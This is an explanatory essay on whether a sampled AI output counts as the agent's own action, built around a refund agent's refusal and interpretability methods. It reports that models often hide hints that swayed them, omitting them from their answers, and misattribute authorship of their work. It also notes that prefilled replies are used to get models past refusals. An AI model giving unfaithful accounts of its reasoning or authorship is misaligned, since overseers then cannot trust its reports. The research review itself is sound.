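| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 30.8% | 57.3 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 40.0% | 33.1 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 44.9% | 17.3 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 49.0% | 3.5 |

At a temperature of 10, the agent's answer has almost nothing to do with the kettle, and a refusal is close to pure noise. So randomness can stop an output from being the agent's own by breaking the connection between the output and what the agent represents. The connection weakens gradually as the temperature rises, and much of it remains at a temperature of 1.

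A system can still be an agent even if some of its outputs aren't its own actions. A clerk might give her decisions over a telephone line so bad that the cashier often hears "refuse" when she has said "approve". She would be as much an agent as ever, though some of the refusals wouldn't be hers. The refund agent differs from her in an important way, because she has made up her mind before the line distorts her words, while the network may have only two scores until the random draw picks a token.

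The table also can't show why the crack affects the network's decision. The network may represent a damaged kettle and a policy that covers damage, or it may react to the word "cracked" and approve just as readily when a customer writes that the price cracked her up.

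## What would interpretability have to show?

An agent that responds to broken kettles and one that responds to the word "cracked" would give most customers the same answer. Engineers could begin to tell the two agents apart by sending requests that say the kettle "came in two pieces". Interpretability researchers would also look at what the network computes between the request and the answer.

To attribute the refusal to the agent, researchers would have to find an internal state that represents a goal or a fact about the case, and show that refusals depend on that state, both in this case and in similar ones. They would also have to find where random variation enters, to tell how much of the outcome the state accounts for.

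### Finding a state that represents something

Researchers often start by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from the network's internal numbers. If the probe can tell damaged items from intact ones in requests it has never seen, the network encodes whether an item is damaged. But the network may not use that information, just as a clerk may remember a customer's accent without letting it affect the refund. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how recent research has moved from what a network encodes to which of its states affect the output.

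A state that represents damage should respond to evidence of damage whether it comes from the customer's words, a photograph or the courier's report. It should also be able to be wrong. If the customer lies that the kettle is cracked, the state should respond as if the kettle were broken, and the agent would then be mistaken about the kettle. A state that only tracked the word "cracked" would still be accurate, since the customer used that word.

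Goals are harder to find than facts. List defines a desire as a representation of a state of things to be achieved, or as a ranking of such states. So if the refund agent has the goal of protecting the retailer from fraud, strengthening the internal state that represents this goal should make the agent refuse suspicious claims more often and ask for more photographs, without changing how it handles ordinary claims. Strengthening a state that only raised the score of the word "refuse" would make the word more likely in every conversation, including one with a customer who asks whether she should refuse a late parcel.

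### Two counterfactuals

On List's account, a mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances.

The idea comes from List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, which uses it to find the right level of detail for a cause. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson target. The crimson color was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so the target's redness made the difference.

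A description can also be too loose. Suppose a drug cures patients at 150 mg or more and does nothing at lower doses, and a patient who took exactly 150 mg recovers. The difference-making cause is a dose of at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" is too loose, because a patient on 100 mg stays ill, and "exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because a patient on 200 mg also recovers.

The exact numbers inside a network are like the crimson of the target, since slightly different numbers would usually have led to the same refusal. List and Menzies describe a similar case in neuroscience, in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys that intended to reach for one of eight targets. A program predicted the target from average firing rates with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many sequences of firing give the same average rate, so, as with the committee member's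 raised arm, the intention is a better candidate for the difference-making cause than the particular sequence on one occasion.

The condition about similar circumstances also keeps the test from being trivial. On David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, "if she had the intention, she would act" is automatically true whenever she had the intention and acted. List and Menzies loosen the theory so that nearly identical situations count too. Engineers who replay the refusal with the same seed are running a similarly trivial test, because they will get the same refusal and learn nothing about what the agent would do for a customer with a different order number.

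Researchers still have to decide which circumstances count as similar, and their choice can determine the result. A state that represents suspicion might lead to refusals for kettles but not for medicines, where the policy is more generous. Whether the state passes the test then depends on whether the test includes medicines. Researchers should therefore choose the range of cases before they look at the answers.

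List and Menzies set probabilistic causes aside, so their conditions don't directly fit an agent that samples its outputs. Suppose the retailer's records flag half of all customers for fraud, and the flag raises the refund agent's refusal rate from 10% to 90%. Some flagged customers still get refunds and some unflagged customers don't, so neither counterfactual is strictly true of the refusals. Researchers can treat the probability of a refusal as the effect, or ask whether the flag caused a single refusal with the random draw held fixed.

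### Changing a state inside the network

Activation patching takes the first course. It copies internal values (activations) from one run of the network into another:

1. The engineers run the agent on a request with the fraud flag and save the activations at every layer.
2. They run it on the same request without the flag. The probability of "refuse" is 10%.
3. They repeat the second run, but at one place in the network they overwrite the activations with the saved ones. The rest of the network then computes as usual.
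4. They read off the new probability of "refuse".

If the probability rises to 75%, that place carries most of the flag's effect. If it stays at 10%, the activations there can't carry the effect on their own. Repeating this at each place maps where information about the flag travels. The engineers read the probability rather than the sampled answer, so the random draw can't affect the measurement.

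Copying in the opposite direction, from the run without the flag into the run with it, tests whether the activations at that place are necessary for refusals. The two directions correspond to List's two counterfactuals, and they can give different results. If two parts of the network each carry the flag, copying either one may be enough to produce refusals, but overwriting either one may change little because the other still carries the flag.

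Steering adds a direction to the agent's activations instead of copying in a state from one particular run. In a simple version, the engineers find the direction by averaging the activations at one layer over many requests with the flag and subtracting the average over requests without it. They then add some multiple of it to the agent's activations while the agent handles new requests. If refusals rise steadily as they add more, the direction behaves like what philosophers call a control variable, a quantity whose changes lead to systematic changes in something else.

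Successful steering shows that a state can affect the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the network normally relies on that state, because a strong enough intervention can produce activations that no real request would.

Interventions also tend to change more than researchers intend. Ravfogel and colleagues tested several, including an edit to a model's parameters that makes it place the Louvre in Rome. They compared text from the original and edited models, using the same random noise for both. Sentences that began with random openings from Wikipedia should have stayed the same, but even this edit, the most precise method they tried, changed 10–15% of the text. In sentences about the Louvre, other facts changed along with the city. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308, and in the edited version, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. So if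 steering makes the refund agent refuse more often, the engineers may have increased something besides its suspicion of fraud.

Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about what the network computes. The engineers write a simple program that they think describes the computation, such as "refuse if the customer has a fraud flag or the item is intact". They match each variable in the program to some part of the network's activations. Then they swap that part between two runs and check whether the output changes as the program predicts.

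Suppose they think one part of the network stores whether the customer has a flag, but a colleague thinks it stores the final verdict. They take two customers without flags, one whose kettle arrived broken, whom the agent would approve, and one whose kettle is intact, whom it would refuse. Then they copy the disputed part from the second run into the first. The agent should still approve if that part stores the flag, since neither customer has one, but refuse if it stores the verdict. Correct predictions over hundreds of such pairs are better evidence than a successful patch, because the hypothesis has to predict when the output will stay the same as well as when it will change.

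### How much does the random draw explain?

Once the engineers know how the flag changes the probabilities, they can calculate how much of the variation in the answers comes from the flag and how much comes from the draw. They count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Half of the customers have the flag, so the overall refusal rate is 50%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is its probability times one minus that probability, which here is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

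The refusal rates of the two groups, 0.9 and 0.1, each differ from the overall rate by 0.4, so the flag explains 0.4², or 0.16, of the variance. The draw accounts for the variance within each group, which is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The flag therefore explains 0.16 of the total 0.25, or 64%.

A system that refuses 55% of customers with the flag and 45% of those without it has the same overall refusal rate and total variance, but the flag explains almost none of that variance.

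| | Refusals rise from 10% to 90% | Refusals rise from 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance the flag explains | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Variance the draw explains | 0.09 | 0.2475 |
| The flag's share | 64% | 1% |
| Refusals of customers with the flag that needed the flag | 8 in 9 | 2 in 11 |

These shares describe a population of cases and change with its makeup. If only 2% of customers had the strong flag, it would explain about 12% of the variance, even though its effect on each of them would be the same.

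The calculation also assumes that the agent computes a 90% chance of refusal for every customer with the flag. It might instead be certain to refuse nine in ten of them because of something else in their orders, and certain to approve the rest. The totals would look the same, but the random draw would not explain who was refused. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by reading the probabilities for each request instead of counting answers. For the kettle, they would compare the two runs token by token. If the text and scores match until the token that decides the outcome, the draw at that token caused the difference. If the scores diverge while the text is still the same, something other than the draw caused the first difference, such as rounding or a fault.

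The last row of the table is about individual refusals. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some factor, given that both occurred. Epidemiologists use it when they want to know whether an exposure caused a particular patient's illness.

Suppose "approve" comes first on the sampling line from 0 to 1. For a customer with the strong flag, it covers draws up to 0.1, and the agent refuses on any higher draw. Without the flag, "approve" would cover draws up to 0.9. A draw of 0.80 therefore leads to a refusal that would have been an approval without the flag, while a draw of 0.95 leads to a refusal either way. Refusals take up 0.9 of the line, and the flag was necessary on 0.8 of the line, so it was necessary for 8 in 9 refusals. For the weak flag, the same calculation gives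 0.1 / 0.55, or 2 in 11.

Tian and Pearl show that this formula needs two assumptions, one of which is that customers with and without the flag are otherwise alike. That is doubtful in the retailer's records, because customers flagged for fraud probably have claims that look odd for other reasons. Engineers can avoid this problem by running the agent on the same request with and without the flag, which is much easier than exposing the same patient twice.

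The other assumption is that the flag never prevents a refusal. Without that assumption, 8 in 9 and 2 in 11 are only the lowest possible values, and the highest is 100% in both systems. The sampling software can produce the highest value if it always puts the more probable token first on the line. In the weak system, "refuse" would then take the stretch up to 0.55 for customers with the flag, and "approve" would take the same stretch for customers without it. Every refusal of a customer with the flag would have been an approval without it. But the flag would still move the refusal rate by only 10 percentage points, so the 100% isn't a good reason to say that the agent cared more about fraud.

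### When the answer depends on the sampler

With three or more options, even a fixed order of tokens can affect the answer. Suppose the agent can also escalate a claim to a manager. With the flag, it approves 20% of claims, refuses 50% and escalates 30%. Without the flag, it approves 50%, refuses 20% and escalates 30%. The agent refuses a flagged customer's claim, and she wants to know whether it would have approved the claim without the flag.

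| How the software samples | Still a refusal | Approval | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a line, in the order approve, refuse, escalate | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| On a line, in the order approve, escalate, refuse | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| By adding noise to each score (Gumbel-max) | 40% | 46% | 14% |

On the first line, her refusal came from a draw between 0.2 and 0.7. Without the flag, "approve" would cover every draw up to 0.5, and so 60% of that range. On the second line, her refusal came from a draw above 0.5, which "approve" would not cover even without the flag. All three samplers give the same probabilities as one another, both with the flag and without it, so no number of fresh runs could tell them apart.

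Ravfogel and colleagues explain this with Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. The lowest level covers which things occur together, the middle level covers what happens if somebody changes something, and the highest covers what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Knowing everything at one level doesn't settle questions at the next. Researchers normally use patching and steering to answer questions at the middle level, but the customer's question is at the highest.

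In Gumbel-max sampling, the third method in the table, the software draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for each token, computes −ln(−ln *u*), adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. SGLang's seeded sampling works this way.

The main attraction of Gumbel-max is a property that *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) calls counterfactual stability. When the probabilities change and the noise stays the same, another token can replace the original only if the new token's probability grew by a larger factor than the original's. Sampling on a line can break this rule. Suppose the options are ordered approve, refuse, escalate, and a change in the request moves their probabilities from 20%, 50% and 30% to 5%, 60% and 35%. A draw of 0.68 gives a refusal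 before the change and an escalation after it, although the probability of refusal grew by the larger factor. With only two options, stability amounts to assuming that the flag never prevents a refusal, so Gumbel-max also gives 8 in 9.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built a sampler of this kind. It stores the state of the random number generator at every token, so someone can change one word of an answer and regenerate the rest with the original noise. In their illustration, a model says that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple", the model thanks the user for asking when it continues with fresh noise, but says that purple is the colour of lavender when it continues with the original noise. Reusing the seed wouldn't be enough, because the altered text has a different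 length when generation restarts, so each draw would be used for the wrong token.

If the sampling noise is held fixed, it can't explain a difference between two outputs. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and kept the same noise, the story began with the same words but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. The new name caused the happy ending by changing the model's probabilities, though we wouldn't call it a reason for that ending.

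If nobody stored the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues can work backwards from the text by generating noise that would have led the model to write exactly those words. They then run the altered model with that noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so this method gives a range of texts the altered model might have written but can't determine which one it would have written.

Stability may not be the right standard. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge the objections that it suits only some applications and that samplers other than Gumbel-max also satisfy it. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which people add random noise to the appeal of each option and choose the one with the highest total. If there are more than two options, and the noise for each is independent and follows the same distribution, only Gumbel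 noise gives softmax probabilities.

The retailer's engineers can look up which sampler the software used, so the retailer doesn't need to settle that debate. But *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* raises a problem that remains even when the sampler is known.

That 2025 paper notes that holding the Gumbel noise fixed always makes the original token more likely than it would be in a fresh run. In the table, 40% of the refusals remain when the flag is removed, although a fresh run without it would refuse only 20% of the time. The fixed noise favours the same word even when the word's meaning has changed. If the agent answered "no" to "Should we pay?" and the engineers changed the question to "Should we refuse?", the fixed noise would still favour "no", which would now mean the customer gets her money.

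The change in the probabilities is therefore the better evidence about attribution. It shows how the flag affects the network's computation, whereas the fixed-draw answer also depends on how a programmer chose to turn random numbers into words.

### What the methods can't settle

More than one explanation may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits (parts of the network) could reproduce the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the tests of causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Larger networks have too many candidate explanations for anyone to check them all.

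How much this matters depends on how the rival explanations differ. "Refuse if the customer has a flag or the item is intact" and "approve if the item is damaged and the customer has no flag" are the same rule in different words, and either would make the refusal depend on the flag. But if one explanation includes a state that represents fraud and the other includes only a shortcut from certain words to "refuse", then whether the agent had a reason at all depends on which explanation is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers requiring only that an explanation predict the behaviour and allow people to change it.

 

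That may be enough to show that a state makes a difference, but it isn't enough to show what the state represents.

Explanations are also incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers may find one real pathway, such as a layer that retrieves facts about Paris, without finding the others behind the same behaviour. It adds that behaviour unfolding over many tokens is still hard to analyse, which is a serious limitation for an agent that writes out its reasons before deciding. Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. If a patch accounts for three-quarters of the flag's effect, the remaining quarter may run through a state that represents fraud in some other way, or through one that doesn't represent fraud at all.

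A complete account of what affects the agent's refusals would not settle whether any of those factors was the agent's reason for refusing. The flag might raise refusals only by making the record longer, which the engineers could check by adding an irrelevant line instead. They could also add a note to the record that the flag was set by mistake, or change the instructions so that it marks loyal customers. If the agent treats the flag as evidence of fraud, the note should remove the flag's effect, and the new instructions should remove or even reverse it. An agent that refused just as often in both cases would be responding to the flag without treating it as a reason for suspicion.

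No search can prove that a cause is absent. One part of a network can stand in for another, so engineers would have to switch parts off in combination. A network with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and more than 10<sup>30</sup> combinations in all. They also can't test every request. If some state has no effect on 1,000 requests chosen at random, the engineers can be 95% confident only that it matters in fewer than about 0.3% of such requests, and they learn little about other kinds of requests.

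If a replay from the recorded text, parameters and random numbers reproduces the refusal bit for bit, they are enough to produce it, and the engineers need not look for a further physical cause. But the replay doesn't rule out that some of the intermediate numbers represented a reason, because the agent may have taken the fraud flag into account through that same arithmetic.

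## What have experiments on language models found?

Researchers have tried some of these methods on language models, mostly with quiz questions, poems and word games. Their results show how a single random draw can determine an answer, and how much information a model holds about what it is about to write or has just written.

### When one token settles the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for points in an answer where a different draw would have changed the conclusion. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and took 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question they did the following:

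1. They had the model write out its reasoning and an answer, and recorded which other tokens it might have written at each step.
2. They went back to every step, put in each token that had a probability of at least 5%, and had the model finish the answer 30 times.
3. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities to estimate how likely each final answer had been at that step.
4. They ran a statistical test for steps where those odds changed suddenly.

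A single question took about a million tokens of generated text.

For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Early in its reasoning, the model was most likely to end with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 it wrote "Mia" where it might have written "Robin", and from then on its answer was almost certain to be Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Some decisive tokens looked trivial. In a maths problem about weekly consumption, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

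A sudden change like this can happen only where the model could easily have sampled a different token. The chance of an answer before a token is sampled equals the average of its chances after each possible token, weighted by those tokens' probabilities. So if the chance of an answer jumps from 50% to 100% at one token, that token had a probability of at most 50%.

| Task | Answers with at least one sudden change | Average chance of avoiding every token that would have shifted the odds sharply |
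|---|---|---|
| Simple yes-or-no puzzles about coins | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| Multiple-choice maths | 30% | 33% |
| Open-ended maths | 27% | 18% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% | 27% |

The middle column describes the answers the model wrote, and the last column describes what might have happened if it had drawn other tokens. In the coin puzzles, no written answer changed course, but fresh draws would usually have included at least one token that shifted the odds. That doesn't mean 80% of fresh answers would have been different, because a later token can shift the odds back.

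Most individual draws hardly matter, though. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. The refund agent's split of 73.1% to 26.9% has an entropy of 0.58, and a fair coin toss has 0.69. When Llama wrote its own chat replies, the median was 0.02, about what you get if one token has a probability of 99.7% and another has the rest. For an ordinary web text it was 1.74, roughly a choice among six equally likely tokens. So the random number makes almost no difference for at least half the tokens in a reply, and chance matters only at a minority of steps.

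Bigelow and colleagues compare this with human speech. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by mistake, probably won't change the rest of the story to match, whereas a language model might. They suggest that people usually have some intention before they speak, while models decide what to say as they go. If that were true of the refund agent, an unlucky draw couldn't go against its verdict, because it wouldn't have one yet, and "refuse" would become its view only after it was written.

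The experiment doesn't establish this, because it examined only text. A model could have internally represented one answer before an unlucky token led it to write another. The results also come from one old model and 210 questions, and newer models that reason at length may recover from a bad token more often.

### Do hidden states register the other paths?

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal states of a small open model, Llama-3.2 3B, while it reasoned. In the main example, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must calculate the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and its likely answer changed to a 3% loss.

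The researchers then tried to steer the model towards the correct answer. They computed a steering direction from 500 runs that ended with that answer and 500 that didn't, and added it at different points in the text. Steering worked fairly well up to token 114 but almost never worked after it. Across the whole text, steering worked better where the model was more likely to give the correct answer without steering (a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales).

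Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before a model has committed to an answer. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was just following what it had written, since any competent reader would expect a loss once the word "loss" is in the text. The steering direction also came from near the end of the text, where the answer had probably already appeared, so it may have represented the written answer more than a decision about it. The correlation comes from a single problem.

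Their second experiment deals with the first of these worries. They trained probes to predict, from Llama's activations at each token, how likely each final answer still was. They trained other probes to do the same from the activations of Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, as it read the same text. If everything useful were in the text, both sets of probes should have done about equally well. On ten maths problems, the error was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

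The gap suggests that Llama's activations contained information about its possible answers that wasn't in its words. But Gemma achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over the simple bet from the words alone. Part of the gap may also be due to Gemma being a smaller model that is less able to extract information from text. The probes also don't show that Llama uses the information in its activations.

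### Planning a rhyme

Poetry is a clearer test of whether a model plans what it will write. Suppose a model has written "The kettle came cracked and a fortnight too late". Its next line might end in "wait" to rhyme, and the words before "wait" have to lead up to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. They used a method that breaks a network's activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one rhyme at the line break and added another, the second line ended differently. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect.

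This is close to an intention in the ordinary sense, since an internal state represents something the model hasn't yet written and affects what it goes on to write. If the rhyme is already settled at the line break, the random draws in the middle of the line mostly affect how the model reaches that rhyme, as chance affects how a person carries out a decision.

Later work gives mixed support. *What's the plan?* describes the Claude study as qualitative and uses simpler methods on many models. It found that steering could change a model's rhyme or its answer to a question. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of open models at more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched activations there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

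These results are compatible, because a model may have the rhyme available at the line break and still work it out again when it reaches the last word.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans a word only if a state representing that word helps cause both the word and the earlier text that prepares for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models met this standard. They had features for "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and removing those features changed the output. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

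Some models plan, but only over short distances and not reliably. These findings don't show that the refund agent settles on a verdict before it writes its reasons. To test this, its engineers could look for a verdict in the activations just before the first word of the reasoning, then patch those activations to see whether the final verdict changes.

### What models pick when any answer would do

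A model can also have a plan when the task doesn't require one. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and collected 50 replies to each with ordinary sampling. They also tested the base model, which was trained to predict text but not to be an assistant. For all eight requests, the assistant's choices were much more concentrated than the base model's.

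We would therefore expect a few favourites among the model's next 50 replies. A different study found something similar by accident in Opus 4, another Anthropic model. Researchers sometimes asked it to report a thought planted in its network when they hadn't planted one. A version with less training to refuse requests often named a thought anyway, and its most common choices were "apple" and "elephant".

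These models weren't asked to randomise, so the results don't show how well they could do it. But a model that relies on sampling can pick evenly among five options only if its network gives each a probability of about 20%.

That would matter if the retailer asked its agent to choose one claim in five for a photograph check without giving it a random number tool. Suppose the network picks the third claim in each group most often and the first only 5% of the time. A cheat who gains £20 from an unchecked claim and loses £80 if caught would earn £15 on average by submitting the first claim in a group. The agent's choices would still be random, but it would have failed to do what it set out to do.

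### Putting a word in the model's mouth

The most direct experiment on whether a model treats an output as its own comes from Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the fact that software can write part of a model's reply for it, which is known as prefilling. The model then continues the conversation as if it had written those words itself. The experiment went like this:

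1. The model sees a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher replaces its reply with a random word that has nothing to do with the sentence, such as "bread".
3. In the next turn, the researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, disowned "bread".

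Lindsey then repeated the test, but this time he steered the model with a pattern of activity that represented bread while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. This made the model more likely to accept "bread" as something it had meant to say. It also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. That explanation was so strange that the model then retreated from it, but in another case the explanation was plausible and the model stood by it.

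Lindsey ran several controls on 50 pairs of sentences and words to test whether any disturbance would make a model more agreeable. Planting an unrelated word didn't account for the effect. Planting the right word after the forced reply, while the model was being asked whether that reply was an accident, had no similar effect either. So the effect depended on a matching state being present when the model could have been forming its answer. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the pattern had made it misread the text.

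Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the effect most strongly, and several older Claude models showed it to some degree. The effect was strongest when he planted the pattern slightly over halfway through the network.

At least part of the model's answer must have come from its earlier internal state, because only that state differed between the two versions of the test. The sentence was the same in both, so the model can't have answered just by looking at it again, working out what it would naturally have said, and finding that "bread" didn't fit.

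### Self-knowledge or a consistency check?

Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The state must affect the report within the network, not through the model reading its own earlier words. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and it isn't enough that the state causes it to say something.

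The forced-word experiment does well on the second and third criteria, because changing the earlier state changed the report even though the visible text stayed the same. Lindsey accepts that he hasn't directly shown the fourth. The results fit the first less well, because in the most striking cases the report was false. The model said it had meant to say "bread", but a researcher had typed the word.

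Lindsey suggests that some part of the network may compare the word in the reply with what the earlier activations predicted, and treat a good match as a sign that the word was intended. Such a check would be useful because people often use prefilled replies to get models to do things they would otherwise refuse.

The check could still be a form of self-knowledge even though researchers can fool it. A report that depends on an internal state will go wrong when somebody tampers with that state. If a neuroscientist planted a memory of locking the door in your brain, you would sincerely report having locked it, but we wouldn't conclude that people never remember what they did.

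The better objection is that the check tests whether a word fits an earlier state, while the model was asked whether that state produced the word. A word can fit a state that didn't produce it, or fail to fit the one that did. Suppose the engineers force the refund agent's verdict in some runs and leave it alone in others, and then ask the agent whether it meant to refuse. If it relied only on a check like this, it would answer as follows.

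| Where "refuse" came from | Probability the network gave it | The agent's likely report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draw by the sampler | 95% | Meant it | The agent's own state largely explains the refusal |
| A draw by the sampler | 2% | An accident | The system wrote it, mostly by chance |
| An engineer | 95% | Meant it | The engineer wrote it, and the agent would probably have done the same |
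| An engineer | 2% | An accident | The engineer wrote it |

The second row is the most relevant to random outputs, because the agent would disown a word that its own sampler chose. That would be partly right, since hardly anything in the network favoured the refusal. In the third row the check fails, because the agent would take responsibility for a word it never wrote. Lindsey didn't test unlikely words that a model had sampled for itself, so the second row is only a prediction. The kettle refusal, at 26.9%, falls somewhere in between.

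Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In another experiment, he told models that he might plant a thought in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the thought in only about 20% of trials, though it never reported one when he had added nothing. When he added meaningless random patterns instead, strong ones still led it to report a thought in 9 out of 100 trials. The words it named followed no apparent pattern, so a model may notice that something is odd and then make up what it was.

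### A follow-up in an open model

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. This isn't an independent replication, since Lindsey worked on both studies, but anyone can download the model and check the result.

The researchers told the model to answer a request and then say whether somebody had written the start of its answer. For example, they might ask it to think of a food, and either let it choose one or start its answer with "Haggis is". A model stores numbers for each token it reads and can consult them later. The researchers replaced the numbers stored for the request to think of a food with those for a request to describe haggis, but didn't change the numbers stored for the answer.

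When the researchers had started the model's answer with "haggis", this swap stopped the model from detecting that they had done so. They tested the swap in five subjects where the model usually did detect it. Before the swap, the model gave a probability of between 56% and 99% that somebody had started its answer. Afterwards, the probability was 16% in one subject and below 1% in the other four.

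The swap also worked in reverse. When the model had freely chosen some other food, replacing its stored request with the one about haggis made it claim that somebody had interfered. This happened in all eight subjects, but the researchers counted a subject as a success if the swap worked at any of the times they tried, which makes a perfect score easier to reach. When they made the swap right at the start of the answer, it worked in five of the eight.

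The swap could change the verdict even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the model assessed that answer. So the model seems to make the comparison when someone asks, rather than keep a running record of whether it is the author. A clerk would be in a similar position if she could tell whether she had approved a refund only by checking the approval against her notes.

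The researchers also found a less explicit kind of recognition. They had five assistant models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all the answers. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own answer than when reading another model's. The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models they tested and in base models. Part of this effect seems to come from a state that tracks how surprising each new token is. The verdict about interference didn't depend on that state, so the two kinds of recognition work differently.

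### Recognising longer answers

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recent models recognise interference in longer texts. The researchers, an independent group that included members of the UK AI Security Institute, began with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose independent games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option and asked the model whether any of the earlier text was not its own.

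Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. It noticed up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning when given a prompt designed to bring out this ability. So a model that claims a passage as its own may not have checked carefully enough to notice an insertion.

The model's statements about whether it had written the text also didn't match its behavior very well. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, in 28% of cases the model disowned the opening but still went along with the inserted preference. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, in 28% of cases it claimed the reply as its own but returned to its own preference. A mismatch in writing style mainly affected whether the model disowned the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its own preference.

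The second result helps with attribution. If the refund agent keeps returning to approval after somebody inserts a refusal, that is evidence of a stable goal, even if the agent can't say who wrote the refusal. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that returning to a usual answer can also be habit.

In records of real programming tasks, the models relied on some poor clues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. In one set of records, the testing software had left hidden formatting marks in GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these marks when explaining its judgement, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the text. So if an engineer asked the refund agent whether it had made a particular refusal, the answer might reflect only whether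 the refusal looked like good work.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many recent models write out their thinking before they answer. Researchers can test whether the thinking or the answer accurately explains the model's choice by adding a misleading hint to the question, such as a remark that points to a wrong option. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

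*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the thinking. The figures varied a lot between models and kinds of hint.

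Random sampling makes such figures harder to interpret. If a model picks a certain wrong option in 10% of runs without a hint and in 40% with one, as many as a quarter of the times it picks that option with the hint might have happened anyway. Researchers who assume that the hint caused every switch to the hinted option will sometimes conclude that the model hid an influence when the hint made no difference. Running each question many times with and without the hint would show how large this problem is.

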